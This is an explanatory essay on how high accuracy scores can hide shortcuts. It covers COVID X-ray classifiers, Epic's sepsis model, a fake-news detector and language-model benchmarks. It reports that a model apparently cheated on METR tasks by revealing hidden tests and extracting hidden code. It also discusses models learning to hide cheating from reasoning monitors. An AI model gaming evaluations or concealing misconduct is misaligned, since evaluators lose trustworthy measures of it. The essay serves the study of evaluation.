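Picking the grass detector for its high score looks like a clear case of Goodhart's law, and *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) counts accuracy measures in machine learning among the law's instances. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four variants and use a stricter definition than the popular saying. For them, a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its measure to collapse. Here the goal is accuracy wherever people will use the model, and the measure is held-out accuracy.

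In **regressional** Goodhart, the measure equals the goal plus some noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. This variant applies to model selection because the best of 20 scores is usually slightly lucky. Reliance on grass is also part of the gap between measure and goal, so selecting for the score selects for it too. But if the noise is independent of the goal and normally distributed, a higher score still means a better model on average. In the table above, models with higher held-out scores do worse where grass is uninformative. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* calls such a reversal among the top scores a strong Goodhart effect and shows that it can arise when extreme values are more common in the noise than in the goal. The cause is more direct with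 grass, because the same change to the model raises its score and lowers its accuracy where grass is uninformative.

The **extremal** case occurs when selection pushes the measure into a range where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. The cow example matches this exactly. A developer who improves an outline detector from 70% to 85% has a better model everywhere. No detector based on the outline alone can score more than 85%, so every point beyond that comes from the grass and makes the model less accurate where grass is uninformative. The relationship between score and goal reverses at 85%, but the developer can't see this from the score alone.

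In **causal** Goodhart, someone intervenes in a way that breaks the link between measure and goal, like a teacher who raises grades by changing them on paper. A developer who let test photographs slip into the training data would be intervening in this way, since that raises the score without making the model better at recognising cows, but comparing finished models is not such an intervention. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of models that score the answers of language models, uses the term differently, describing causal Goodhart as a generalisation of the regressional kind. Its example is answer length, which may go with quality only because informative answers tend to be long. That is very close to a spurious feature, but Manheim and Garrabrant treat an overlooked shared cause as regressional or extremal unless somebody acts on it.

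In the **adversarial** variant, another agent with different goals exploits the measure. This does not describe training, because neither a cow classifier nor gradient descent has goals, but it can describe the people involved. For example, a company that knows its customers compare products by benchmark score has a reason to raise the score whether or not the product improves.

The comparison with Goodhart's law therefore works for selection, mainly in its regressional and extremal forms, but it does not explain why a high score can hide a spurious feature in the first place. Suppose a programmer writes a rule that answers "cow" whenever a photograph is mostly green, tests it once and gets 95%. The score hides the rule's reliance on an irrelevant feature, even though nobody optimised the rule or compared it with alternatives. The same can happen with a single trained model that nobody chose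 for its held-out score. Training does optimise a closely related measure, accuracy on the training photographs, so Goodhart's law may still apply to the trained model, but it does not explain why the handwritten rule's score is misleading.

Misplaced trust does not require any optimisation either. A person who takes a score of 95% as proof that the model recognises cows is just as mistaken if nobody ever optimised for that score. The essay *Goodhart's Law and Why Measurement is Hard* similarly distinguishes treating a measure as the thing itself, as people do with IQ and intelligence, from using it to steer decisions.

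A developer could correct for the luck of picking the best of 20 scores by testing on new photographs from the same source, but the grass detector would still score about 95% on them.

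## Which well-scoring systems turned out to depend on spurious features?

The grass detector is a made-up example, but researchers have found similar faults in real systems. Three well-documented cases are systems for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays, sepsis in hospital patients, and fake news. Each scored well enough to be published or sold, and researchers found the fault only when they ran a different kind of test.

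### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

In 2020, when some places did not have enough laboratory tests for COVID-19, several research teams reported neural networks that could accurately detect the disease in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained similar networks on similar data to find out what such networks were learning. Their networks also did very well on held-out images.

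Little in the method looked suspicious. The network used DenseNet-121, a popular design for reading X-rays, and its training started, as is common, on a large collection of everyday photographs. The data included more than 100,000 images, and the test X-rays were new to the network.

All 112,120 X-rays without COVID-19 came from a single American hospital, the clinical centre of the National Institutes of Health. The 408 X-rays with COVID-19 came from an online collection of figures in scientific papers and pictures from websites. (With so few positives, a program that labelled every X-ray "no COVID-19" would be 99.6% accurate, which is why the researchers used the AUROC.) Any systematic difference between the hospital's archive and the online collection therefore matched the diagnosis perfectly. The held-out data came from the same two sources, so a network that recognised only the source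 could have achieved a perfect score.

DeGrave and colleagues then tested the networks on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain, where the positive and negative images came from more similar sources. The networks lost half of their predictive performance. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did well on held-out Spanish images and badly on the American and online ones, although the researchers had expected the Spanish images to be safer training data. The Spanish negatives came from one hospital and the positives from several, at different times, so the two groups still differed in ways unrelated to the disease.

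As with the camera traps, the fall could have had other causes, and the researchers checked two. To see whether the network was too complex for the data, they tested two simpler models, but the gap was no smaller. The COVID-19 label might also have had different meanings in the two collections. An X-ray in a scientific paper probably shows visible signs of the disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and an infected patient's X-ray can look normal. The researchers therefore counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, and the gap remained.

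Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. For these networks, the maps sometimes highlighted the lungs. They also frequently highlighted the laterality marker, a letter on the X-ray that shows which side of the patient is which, along with arrows, the edges of the image and the outline of the heart. Radiologists don't normally look for COVID-19 in any of these other places.

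A highlighted region might still have little influence on the prediction, so the researchers edited the images. They swapped the laterality markers of a positive and a negative X-ray. The marker style more common among positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the other style lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect. The researchers also moved the collarbone region to the top border of the image, imitating a difference in how the two sources positioned their patients, and the predicted odds rose again.

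The networks could have learned genuine signs of disease from these data. The researchers trained a separate network to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones and vice versa. It changed the density of the lungs much as a radiologist would expect, but it also added or removed markers and altered the borders.

Some of the irrelevant cues also worked in Spain. Patient positioning differed between positive and negative images in both collections, and networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both. If men made up more of the positive cases in both collections, for example, a network could do better than chance by recognising men. The networks kept half of their performance in Spain, and some of that half may therefore also have come from shortcuts.

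From this, DeGrave and colleagues conclude that signs of COVID-19 account for only a minority of their networks' performance. They infer this by attributing all of the lost half to shortcuts and then subtracting an unknown amount from the rest. The marker swaps show that the markers influence the networks' answers, but not how much of the score depends on them. The researchers also tested their own copies of the published systems, so their conclusion applies to the originals only as far as the copies resemble them. Still, the original developers had combined their data in the same way, and a high held-out score on such data was not evidence that a network could detect the disease.

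### A sepsis alert in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States. Early antibiotics and fluids reduce the risk of dying, so an early warning would be valuable. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes electronic health record software, released a model that calculates a sepsis score between 0 and 100 from a patient's record and updates it several times an hour. Each hospital chooses a threshold, and a score at or above it triggers an alert.

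Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis model from studies at three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic developed the model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, and that hundreds of hospitals used it. This wide use was limited evidence that the model worked, because it came as part of record-keeping software that hospitals needed anyway. That software serves 54% of American patients, according to University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

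In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine and found an AUROC of 0.63. The model produced alerts in 18% of stays but still missed 1,709 (67%) of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. Of the 843 it did flag, 660 received timely antibiotics anyway, leaving 183 for whom an alert might have made a difference.

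Part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came from the definition of sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, objected that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes alone, though he did not think its analysis was wrong, as University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports. Hospitals bill for conditions their staff have recognised and treated, so this definition probably favours a model that picks up what the staff already suspect. Epic replied in a statement to TechTarget that the model would likely have identified those 183 patients, who might otherwise have been missed, and that it had identified patients up to four hours before clinicians did.

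Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, asked whether the model was predicting sepsis or only detecting that clinicians already suspected it. Suppose a doctor orders blood cultures at noon and antibiotics at one o'clock, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at two. The usual evaluation counts an alert at half past one as a correct prediction because it comes before the official onset, even though treatment has begun. In 85% of the stays with sepsis at Michigan, clinicians had ordered a relevant treatment or test before the patient met the criteria.

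The researchers call this problem label leakage. To measure it, they scored each of 77,582 stays at the same hospital system by the model's highest prediction up to a cut-off time, then moved the cut-off earlier.

| Predictions included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
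| Only those before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs of treatment were orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures or a blood lactate test, which clinicians use when they suspect sepsis. Before the first of these orders, the model ranked patients no better than chance. Hans similarly did badly when the person in front of him didn't know the answer. Blood cultures mattered most, with an AUROC of 0.53 before the first culture order, compared with 0.61 before the first order for fluids. Clinicians often order cultures when they already strongly suspect sepsis.

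But leakage accounts for only part of the fall from 0.62 to 0.47, because earlier predictions are also based on less information. Patients with sepsis had a median of 22 orders on record at the first sign of treatment and 79 by the time they met the criteria. The scoring method may have contributed as well. Patients with sepsis met the criteria a median of five hours after admission, while patients without it stayed for a median of 86 hours, which gave their scores more time to reach a high value. That might even explain why the AUROC was slightly below 0.5.

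Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographic data and past visits but none of the clinicians' orders. Its AUROC fell too, from 0.60 to 0.51. The comparison model lost 0.09 and Epic's lost 0.15, so by a rough estimate, about three fifths of Epic's drop came from predicting earlier and two fifths from losing the traces of clinicians' suspicions. The estimate is rough because both models ended up close to chance and had little further to fall. Epic's model gave these hospitals almost no useful warning before their staff acted.

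Epic's formula is proprietary, but its inputs included antibiotics. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspected that some of the data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion", as Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* reports. Unlike a laterality marker, an antibiotic order probably goes with sepsis in every hospital, so a test at another hospital might not expose a model that relies on it. But the order, like the surgical ink on skin lesions, appears only after a clinician has decided to act, so it is a poor basis for an early warning.

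An Epic spokesperson told Becker's that other organisations had published evidence that the model benefits patients. Such studies could show benefits that an AUROC doesn't measure, since an alert might speed up treatment even when a clinician already suspects sepsis. The model's accuracy also varied widely between sites. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in external tests. The pooled AUROC in the meta-analysis was 0.65, and the differences between sites were far too large to be due to chance. The Michigan result therefore does not establish how the model performed elsewhere.

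In 2022 Epic released a second version, which hospitals can adjust to their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems and found AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92. When they counted only predictions made before the first sign that clinicians had recognised sepsis, the range was 0.80 to 0.90. Two features of the study could have made the model look better than it was. The study counted patients as having sepsis only if they received both cultures and antibiotics, and staff were receiving the alerts, which may have prompted some of those orders. The alerts seem the less serious concern, because the rate of sepsis at the four sites stayed about the same after the new version arrived.

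Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided the second problem by hiding the scores from staff. They tested the model on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, another American health system. The AUROC was 0.89 under the same general definition of sepsis, and it did not fall when they counted only predictions made before the first order for blood cultures or for antibiotics. It fell to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before the first lactate order, so the new version may still rely partly on clinicians' suspicions. But the evidence is mixed, because the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how many alerts are correct at different thresholds, rose from 0.24 to 0.38 in that comparison. This may be only because sepsis was more common among the remaining patients.

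The second version seems to have fixed much of the original fault, but it still produces many false alarms. At the four sites Wong, Currey and colleagues studied, 13% to 26% of its alerts were correct when the threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases. According to Epic, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

### A fake-news detector that recognised the publisher

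The third case concerns one of the most widely used collections of articles for training fake-news detectors. Published models regularly score above 99% accuracy on it. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) examines what these scores mean. The paper is a preprint by one independent researcher, so its findings need more caution than a peer-reviewed result, but the code is public and others can rerun the analysis.

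Verma used a simple model that counts words and two-word phrases and gives each one a weight. It was 99.1% accurate on 7,766 held-out articles, with only 68 errors. Much of the audit reports F1, a score between 0 and 1 that combines precision P, the share of flagged articles that really are fake, with recall R, the share of fake articles that the model flags:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The word-counting model had an F1 of 0.9905.

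By the usual standards this was a solid result. The collection contains nearly 45,000 articles, other random splits of the data gave almost the same score, and published models of very different kinds also scored highly. Verma treats the similar scores across models as a warning. To decide whether a claim is true, a reader usually needs evidence from outside the article. If counting words works about as well as a much more sophisticated method, the models are probably relying on surface features of the text.

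All 21,417 real articles in the collection came from the news agency Reuters, and the 23,481 fake ones came from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. A model could therefore get nearly every answer right by recognising the publisher, and high scores on this collection likely depend on doing so.

The easiest shortcut was the topic label attached to each article. Real articles are labeled "politicsNews" or "worldnews", while fake ones have six other labels. A model given only this label had an F1 of 1.000. This is a serious flaw in the collection, but it only affects detectors that take the label as an input.

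One obvious giveaway in the text was the name Reuters, which appeared in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. Many articles were also duplicated, so 19.4% of the test articles appeared word for word in the training data. Verma removed the name and the duplicates and trained a second word-counting model of a slightly different type. Its F1 fell only from 0.9935 to 0.9814.

The remaining difference was in house style. Words such as "said" and the names of weekdays pointed to a real article, while "video", "featured" and "getty" (from picture credits) pointed to a fake one. Deleting the 1,000 most informative words still left an F1 of 0.926, so there was no single feature, like the grass, that a developer could find and remove. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a similar case, in which many weak cues add up to a strong one. The style was also easy to learn, since 543 training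 articles were enough for an F1 of 0.933.

Verma then returned to the first model and tested it on topics missing from its training data. The training set contained real articles on politics and fake articles under three of the labels, and the test set contained real articles on world news and fake articles under the other three.

| | Familiar topics | New topics |
|---|---|---|
| Share of test articles that are fake | 46.1% | 11.9% |
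| Fake articles that the model flagged | 98.8% | 95.0% |
| Real articles that it flagged by mistake | 0.6% | about 5.5% |
| F1 | 0.9905 | 0.8067 |
| Average precision | 0.9995 | 0.9475 |

Most of the 18-point fall in F1 comes from the smaller share of fake articles in the new-topic test. That test contained about 9,700 real articles, so an error rate of 5.5% produced about 530 false alarms, alongside about 1,250 fake articles correctly flagged. If fake articles had made up 46.1% of the test as before, the same error rate would have produced only about 84 false alarms alongside the same 1,250 correct detections. When Verma removed real articles at random until the proportions matched, F1 rose to 0.9427. The change in proportions therefore explains nearly 14 of the 18 points, and the other almost five are a real loss in performance.

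Verma prefers to measure that loss by average precision, which summarises precision over all possible thresholds and fell by 5.2 points. Verma mistakenly treats this measure as unaffected by the proportions of the two classes. Precision falls when the positive class becomes rarer, and average precision can fall with it. Dutta and colleagues make the same point about the corresponding measure for sepsis. The average of the model's accuracy on fake articles and its accuracy on real ones is a cleaner measure, and it fell from 99.1% to 94.8%. A real loss of four or five points therefore seems well supported.

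That is a modest drop for a model that had little besides style to rely on, but the test was also mild. The real articles about new topics still came from Reuters, so recognising Reuters would still have worked quite well. Similarly, testing on later articles hardly lowered the scores, because the publishers had not changed their style.

A larger model did worse on the new topics. Verma trained DistilBERT, a language model with about 66 million parameters (small by current standards), on the same articles. Its F1 on familiar topics was 0.9993, higher than the word counter's. On new topics its average precision fell by 12.9 points, and its F1 was only 0.689 even with the class proportions matched. Its F1 on held-out articles from the training topics was 0.9995, so choosing a model by held-out score would again have favoured the one that did worse on new topics.

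Verma concludes that added capacity exploits the shortcut more efficiently. That may be right, but the experiment compares only two models. Verma also gave the larger model punctuation and digits that the word counter did not receive, intending this as an advantage. Punctuation is part of a publisher's style too, so the extra input may account for some of the extra loss. Each model also had a single random seed, so chance may explain part of the difference, as it did among the copies of BERT.

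Verma tried three of the trained models on LIAR, a separate collection of political statements that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated. Their AUROCs were between 0.54 and 0.57, close to chance, and none was more accurate than always giving the more common answer. The paper calls this the decisive test, which seems too strong, because the LIAR statements average 18 words and the articles 415. A model that had learned something relevant about full articles might still fail on a single sentence. The informative words are better evidence, because they show directly that the word counter was distinguishing a news agency's prose from that of websites with videos and picture credits.

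## Do language models earn benchmark scores in the same way?

Researchers trained the fake-news detectors on one collection of articles for one task. A large language model learns from trillions of words from many sources, and developers compare models by their scores on public benchmarks in medicine, mathematics, programming and other subjects. These scores can also come from something other than the ability the benchmark's makers wanted to measure. The form of a question can hint at the answer, the model may have seen the question during training, or it may exploit the program that grades its work. Each of these problems needs a different kind of check.

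### Cues in the form of the question

Many benchmarks are multiple-choice, and the options alone can give the answer away. *BenchMarker* (2026), which presents a toolkit for finding flaws in such benchmarks, reports a test on twelve of them. For 49% of the items, the right option could be found without the question. Accuracy was 84.5% on those items and 69.0% on the rest. Some of the 49% were lucky guesses, and the gap in accuracy may be partly because questions with an obvious answer are easier.

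Researchers detect a cue by changing a question's form but not its substance. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from a medical benchmark and replaced the right option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right answer to 68 of them, and six models answered those 68 in both forms. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 63 correct answers to 57, and o3-mini from 65 to 54. Both models write out long reasoning before they answer. The other four lost 18 to 26 correct answers each, and the weakest fell from 81% to 43%.

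Bedi and colleagues take the drop as a sign of pattern matching, because the underlying medicine had not changed. But the new questions are harder in one respect, because a model has to reject every treatment on the list to choose "None of the other answers", rather than just recognise the right one. Models may also avoid the phrase. *LANTERN* (2026) reports that replacing a wrong option with "None of these" slightly raised most models' accuracy on all but one of its benchmarks, as we would expect if models rarely choose that option.

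In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) removed the correct option from 1,118 multiple-choice mathematics questions and told models to abstain if no option was valid. Models lost a point for a wrong choice and nothing for abstaining. On the original questions, GPT-5 scored 98.3% and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 96.7%. With the correct option removed, GPT-5 still picked a wrong option on 10.2% of the questions it had answered correctly every time in their original form. The equivalent figure for Claude Sonnet 5 was 19.4%.

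A model that had worked out the answer and checked it against the options should have found it missing. Some remaining options may have been equivalent to the deleted one, although the researchers tried to filter out such questions. When the instructions mentioned the penalty but not that every option might be wrong, the rate for Gemini 3.0 Flash rose from 9.1% to 31.2%. Doubling the penalty made almost no difference.

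Other benchmarks pair each question with an image, and researchers can check whether a model relies on the image by leaving it out. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu et al., 2025) did this with questions from two medical journals. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on one set and from 86.6% to 82.9% on the other. Since the text describes the patient, a doctor could probably answer some of these questions without the image too. The researchers therefore selected 175 questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer from the text alone. Random guessing would get 20% of these right.

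| Options shown to GPT-5 | With the image | Without the image |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| Same options in a new order | 70.9% | 32.0% |
| All four wrong options replaced with irrelevant ones | 90.9% | 20.0% |

Without the image, GPT-5's accuracy fell to chance when the wrong options were replaced with ones from other questions. The original wrong options must have helped it, either because they made the right one easier to guess or because the model had seen the question and its options before. This test cannot distinguish between these explanations. The drop after reordering amounts to ten questions and could be random variation. GPT-4o usually declined to answer without the image, which was the most sensible response of any model, and so it received the lowest score, 3.4%.

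Newer models still do well without images. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on six benchmarks. Without the images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. One of the benchmarks, MMMU-Pro, had already been filtered to remove questions that models could answer from text alone, yet GPT-5.1 got 48% of the remaining questions right without images, compared with 76% with them.

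The same researchers trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, it outscored all the large models that were given the X-rays, and it outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average.

Asadi and colleagues suggest deleting every question that any of the models being compared gets right without the image. This left about a quarter of the questions in the three benchmarks they tried and changed the models' ranking on two of them. But the filter also removes questions that a model guessed correctly by luck. If three models guessed independently among five options, it would delete 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of the questions that need the image. It also leaves behind questions whose text suggests a wrong answer. On one benchmark of microscope images, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% after the filtering, which is worse than guessing. The researchers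 therefore use the new scores to compare those models, not to measure any model's visual ability.

Language models can also rely on grammatical cues. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) further trained OLMo-2, an open language model, on facts from Wikipedia. The facts on each subject, such as which country a place is in, all used the same sequence of parts of speech. The largest version, with 13 billion parameters, completed 94% of facts correctly in their usual sentence pattern and 40% in another subject's pattern. When the researchers kept the usual pattern but swapped in words of opposite meaning, the model still gave the original answer 93% of the time.

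The researchers built the correlation into the data for this experiment, so it shows that a language model can learn such a cue, but not how often models learn one in ordinary training. The researchers also tested finished models. GPT-4o's accuracy at judging whether a message was positive or negative fell from 69% to 36% when they reworded the instructions using patterns from other tasks. They call this result speculative because they do not know whether OpenAI trained GPT-4o on the data the patterns came from.

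### Questions seen in training

The developer of an X-ray classifier can keep test images out of the training data. This is much harder to do with a public benchmark when a language model is trained on a large part of the internet, because the benchmark's questions and often their solutions are online.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs from open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of the bug and the project's code, and succeeds if its fix passes hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes signs that models had seen the solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible. For one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not mention. The model's written reasoning referred to the parameter and to the software version that introduced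 it.

The other sign came from a test in which OpenAI gave GPT-5 the tasks and their solutions, then let it question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns to find out what they remembered. A separate model checked that GPT-5 had not leaked too much in its questions. All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks, and Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. This proves the models had been exposed to those tasks, but it does not show how many points the exposure added to their scores. A model may also have learned from a solution it cannot recite.

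Faulty tests make such exposure more useful. OpenAI had engineers review the 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these, or about 82 problems, which is 16% of the benchmark. Most of the faulty problems had tests that required an unstated detail, such as a function's name, or checked for features that the task had not requested. A model that had not seen the problems before could therefore hardly score above 84%, and the best score had already reached 80.9%. Near that limit, remembering a function's name can raise a model's score more than better programming can. OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

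OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. The best score on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that solved every sound task and failed every broken one would score about 70%, so if the estimate is right, the best model passed at least a third of the broken tasks.

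Memory is probably not the main reason, because models recalled far less of SWE-bench Pro in OpenAI's earlier probes, and none could reproduce a complete fix. More likely, some tests check too little and let incomplete fixes pass. Human reviewers judged this to be the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and an automated review flagged it as the main fault in 4.1%. The audit of SWE-bench Verified would have missed many such faults because it covered only problems that o3 had often failed.

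Researchers can also look for memorised answers by altering the questions slightly. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026), GPT-5.2 predicted the output of programs correctly 99% of the time with the original inputs. Its accuracy fell by about a fifth with altered inputs, and it was right on all the inputs for only 56% of the programs. Memorisation could explain this, but the new inputs may also have been harder. The 56% figure is also a stricter measure, because a program counts only if every answer is right. A model that is right 80% of the time will be right three times in a row only about half the time, if its errors are independent.

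### Exploiting the scoring program

A model that can run code can sometimes exploit the tests instead of doing the task. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, encountered this in June 2026 when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR summarises performance as a 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

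METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In some tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol submitted intermediate versions of its work that contained code to reveal the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted those attempts.

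| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The estimates differ so much because few tasks are long enough to matter at this level. According to The Decoder, only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, and leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

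METR considers none of the three numbers robust. Counting every cheating attempt as a failure probably understates what the model can do, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. But if METR missed any cheating, even 11.3 hours would be too high. METR judged from other benchmark scores and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

A model's final score looks the same whether or not it cheated in this way, so detecting the cheating requires examining how the model reached its result. METR had access to the model's written reasoning as well as its answers. METR warns that a future model with less visible misconduct could be more worrying, because the model might only have become better at avoiding detection.

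### When the score is part of the training

Developers also use scores to train language models. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to score the preferred answer in each pair higher. Developers then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. They usually check a reward model by measuring how often it agrees with people on held-out pairs, but high agreement, like high held-out accuracy, can hide a reliance on irrelevant features.

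Suppose people always prefer the answer with more correct facts, and writers need 50 words for each fact. A reward model gives one point per fact and one point per 100 words. An answer with six facts and 300 words gets nine points, while one with four facts and 200 words gets six. The reward model agrees with people on every held-out pair, but so would one that ignored length, so the agreement rate can't show that a third of each score comes from length.

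Training then breaks the link between facts and length. A new fact with its 50 words adds 1.5 points, while 50 words of padding add only half a point. But the language model can keep adding padding after it runs out of relevant facts. Padded to 800 words, the answer with four facts gets 12 points and beats the better answer. The more thoroughly a developer optimises for this reward, the longer the answers become, which is the extremal form of Goodhart's law.

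Real people may prefer somewhat longer answers. A reward model that has learned this preference could still score answers wrongly at lengths that nobody was asked to compare. The same can happen with headings, bullet points or bold type. A developer can test for this by padding or reformatting an answer without changing its content and checking whether its score rises.

Training can also make a detection method less reliable. METR approves of OpenAI's decision not to train its models against their written reasoning, because this would pressure a model to conceal its intentions. If developers penalised a model whenever its reasoning mentioned cheating, it might keep cheating without mentioning it.

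### Does varied training data solve the problem?

There is a good argument that language models should depend less on any one cue than the classifiers in earlier sections did. A cue that works in one data source often fails in another, so combining many sources weakens its correlation with the right answer. In the earlier example with equally easy features, the weight on grass settled at 1.47 when grass agreed with the label in 95% of the photographs. If more varied photographs lowered that share to 60%, the weight would fall to 0.20.

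Collecting data from more sources weakens only the cues that vary between sources. Almost every multiple-choice test has some wrong options that are easy to rule out, so collecting more tests would not make that cue much less useful. A larger collection of text is also more likely to contain the benchmark itself.

The direct evidence is limited. More varied training recordings reduced the differences between Ginjala and colleagues' speech recognisers but did not remove them. In Shaib and colleagues' experiment, further training on some 21,600 examples was enough to make OLMo-2's answers depend on sentence patterns, even though the model had already learned from about three trillion tokens (words or parts of words). The version with 13 billion parameters was affected at least as much as the one with a billion.

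Comparisons between models offer more support, though newer models differ in size and training method as well as data. Gu and colleagues found that newer models did better even under their stricter tests, but only modestly. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) placed long strings of meaningless words before benchmark questions. GPT-5.5 was the most stable of the models they ran without extended reasoning, and its average accuracy changed by less than one point on each of four benchmarks. But its accuracy fell by 10 points on the worst-affected tenth of questions in one benchmark. GPT-5.4 lost 26 points on its worst-affected tenth, while the older GPT-4.1 lost 20.

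*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest results on ruling out options. The researchers took five questions about the same passage, merged their 20 options into one list, and asked models to match each question with its answer. A model that recognises the right answers should do as well as before, while one that rules out a few weak options will do worse. When the researchers filled the list with unrelated options instead, no text model did worse than on the ordinary test, so the length of the list does not explain lower scores on the merged test.

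| Model | Ordinary test | Merged options | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.5% | 92.3% | 3.2 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 80.8% | 66.9% | 13.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.4% | 46.7% | 23.7 points |

Eltahir and colleagues conclude that strong models mostly recognise their answers, and the differences support this. But a strong model also has fewer questions on which ruling out options could help. Gemini 3.8 Flash missed 7.7% of the questions with merged options and scored 3.2 points higher on the ordinary test, recovering 42% of what it had missed. For Qwen2.5-7B the share is 44%, and for all eleven text models it lies between 34% and 47%, with no clear trend from weak to strong. Guessing alone would recover about a fifth of the missed points. The stronger models therefore seem to have needed to rule out options less often, but when they did not recognise an answer, they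 gained about as much from this shortcut as the weaker ones.

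## How does a high score change what users check?

Someone who uses a model at work has to decide which of its answers to accept and which to check, and its accuracy score is often the main thing they know about it. It is sensible to check an accurate model less. Suppose a check costs c and always reveals an error, an uncaught error costs L, and the model is wrong with probability p. Checking an answer is then worthwhile if

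pL > c

At 70% accuracy, checking an answer is worthwhile if missing an error would be more than about three times as bad as having to do the check. At 95% accuracy, missing an error would have to be more than 20 times as bad.

But the score gives only the average value of p. The grass detector is wrong on 5% of photographs overall but on every photograph of a cow away from pasture, so checking those photographs would be worthwhile even if an error were only slightly worse than the effort of checking. A user who knows only the overall score will check them as rarely as the rest. The calculation also assumes that people adjust their behaviour to fit the accuracy figure, and experiments suggest that they do so only roughly.

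### How a stated accuracy affects reliance

In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) asked 1,994 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to predict the outcomes of forty real speed dates. For each date, participants read about the two people, including how one had rated the other, and predicted whether the rater would want to meet again. They then saw a model's prediction and could change their answer.

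The researchers randomly assigned participants to read that the model's accuracy on held-out data was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%, or to read no figure. All the figures were true, because the researchers had built four models with those accuracies on 500 held-out speed daters. All four models made the same predictions for the forty dates, so every participant received identical help. After twenty dates, participants saw their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was 80% for everybody.

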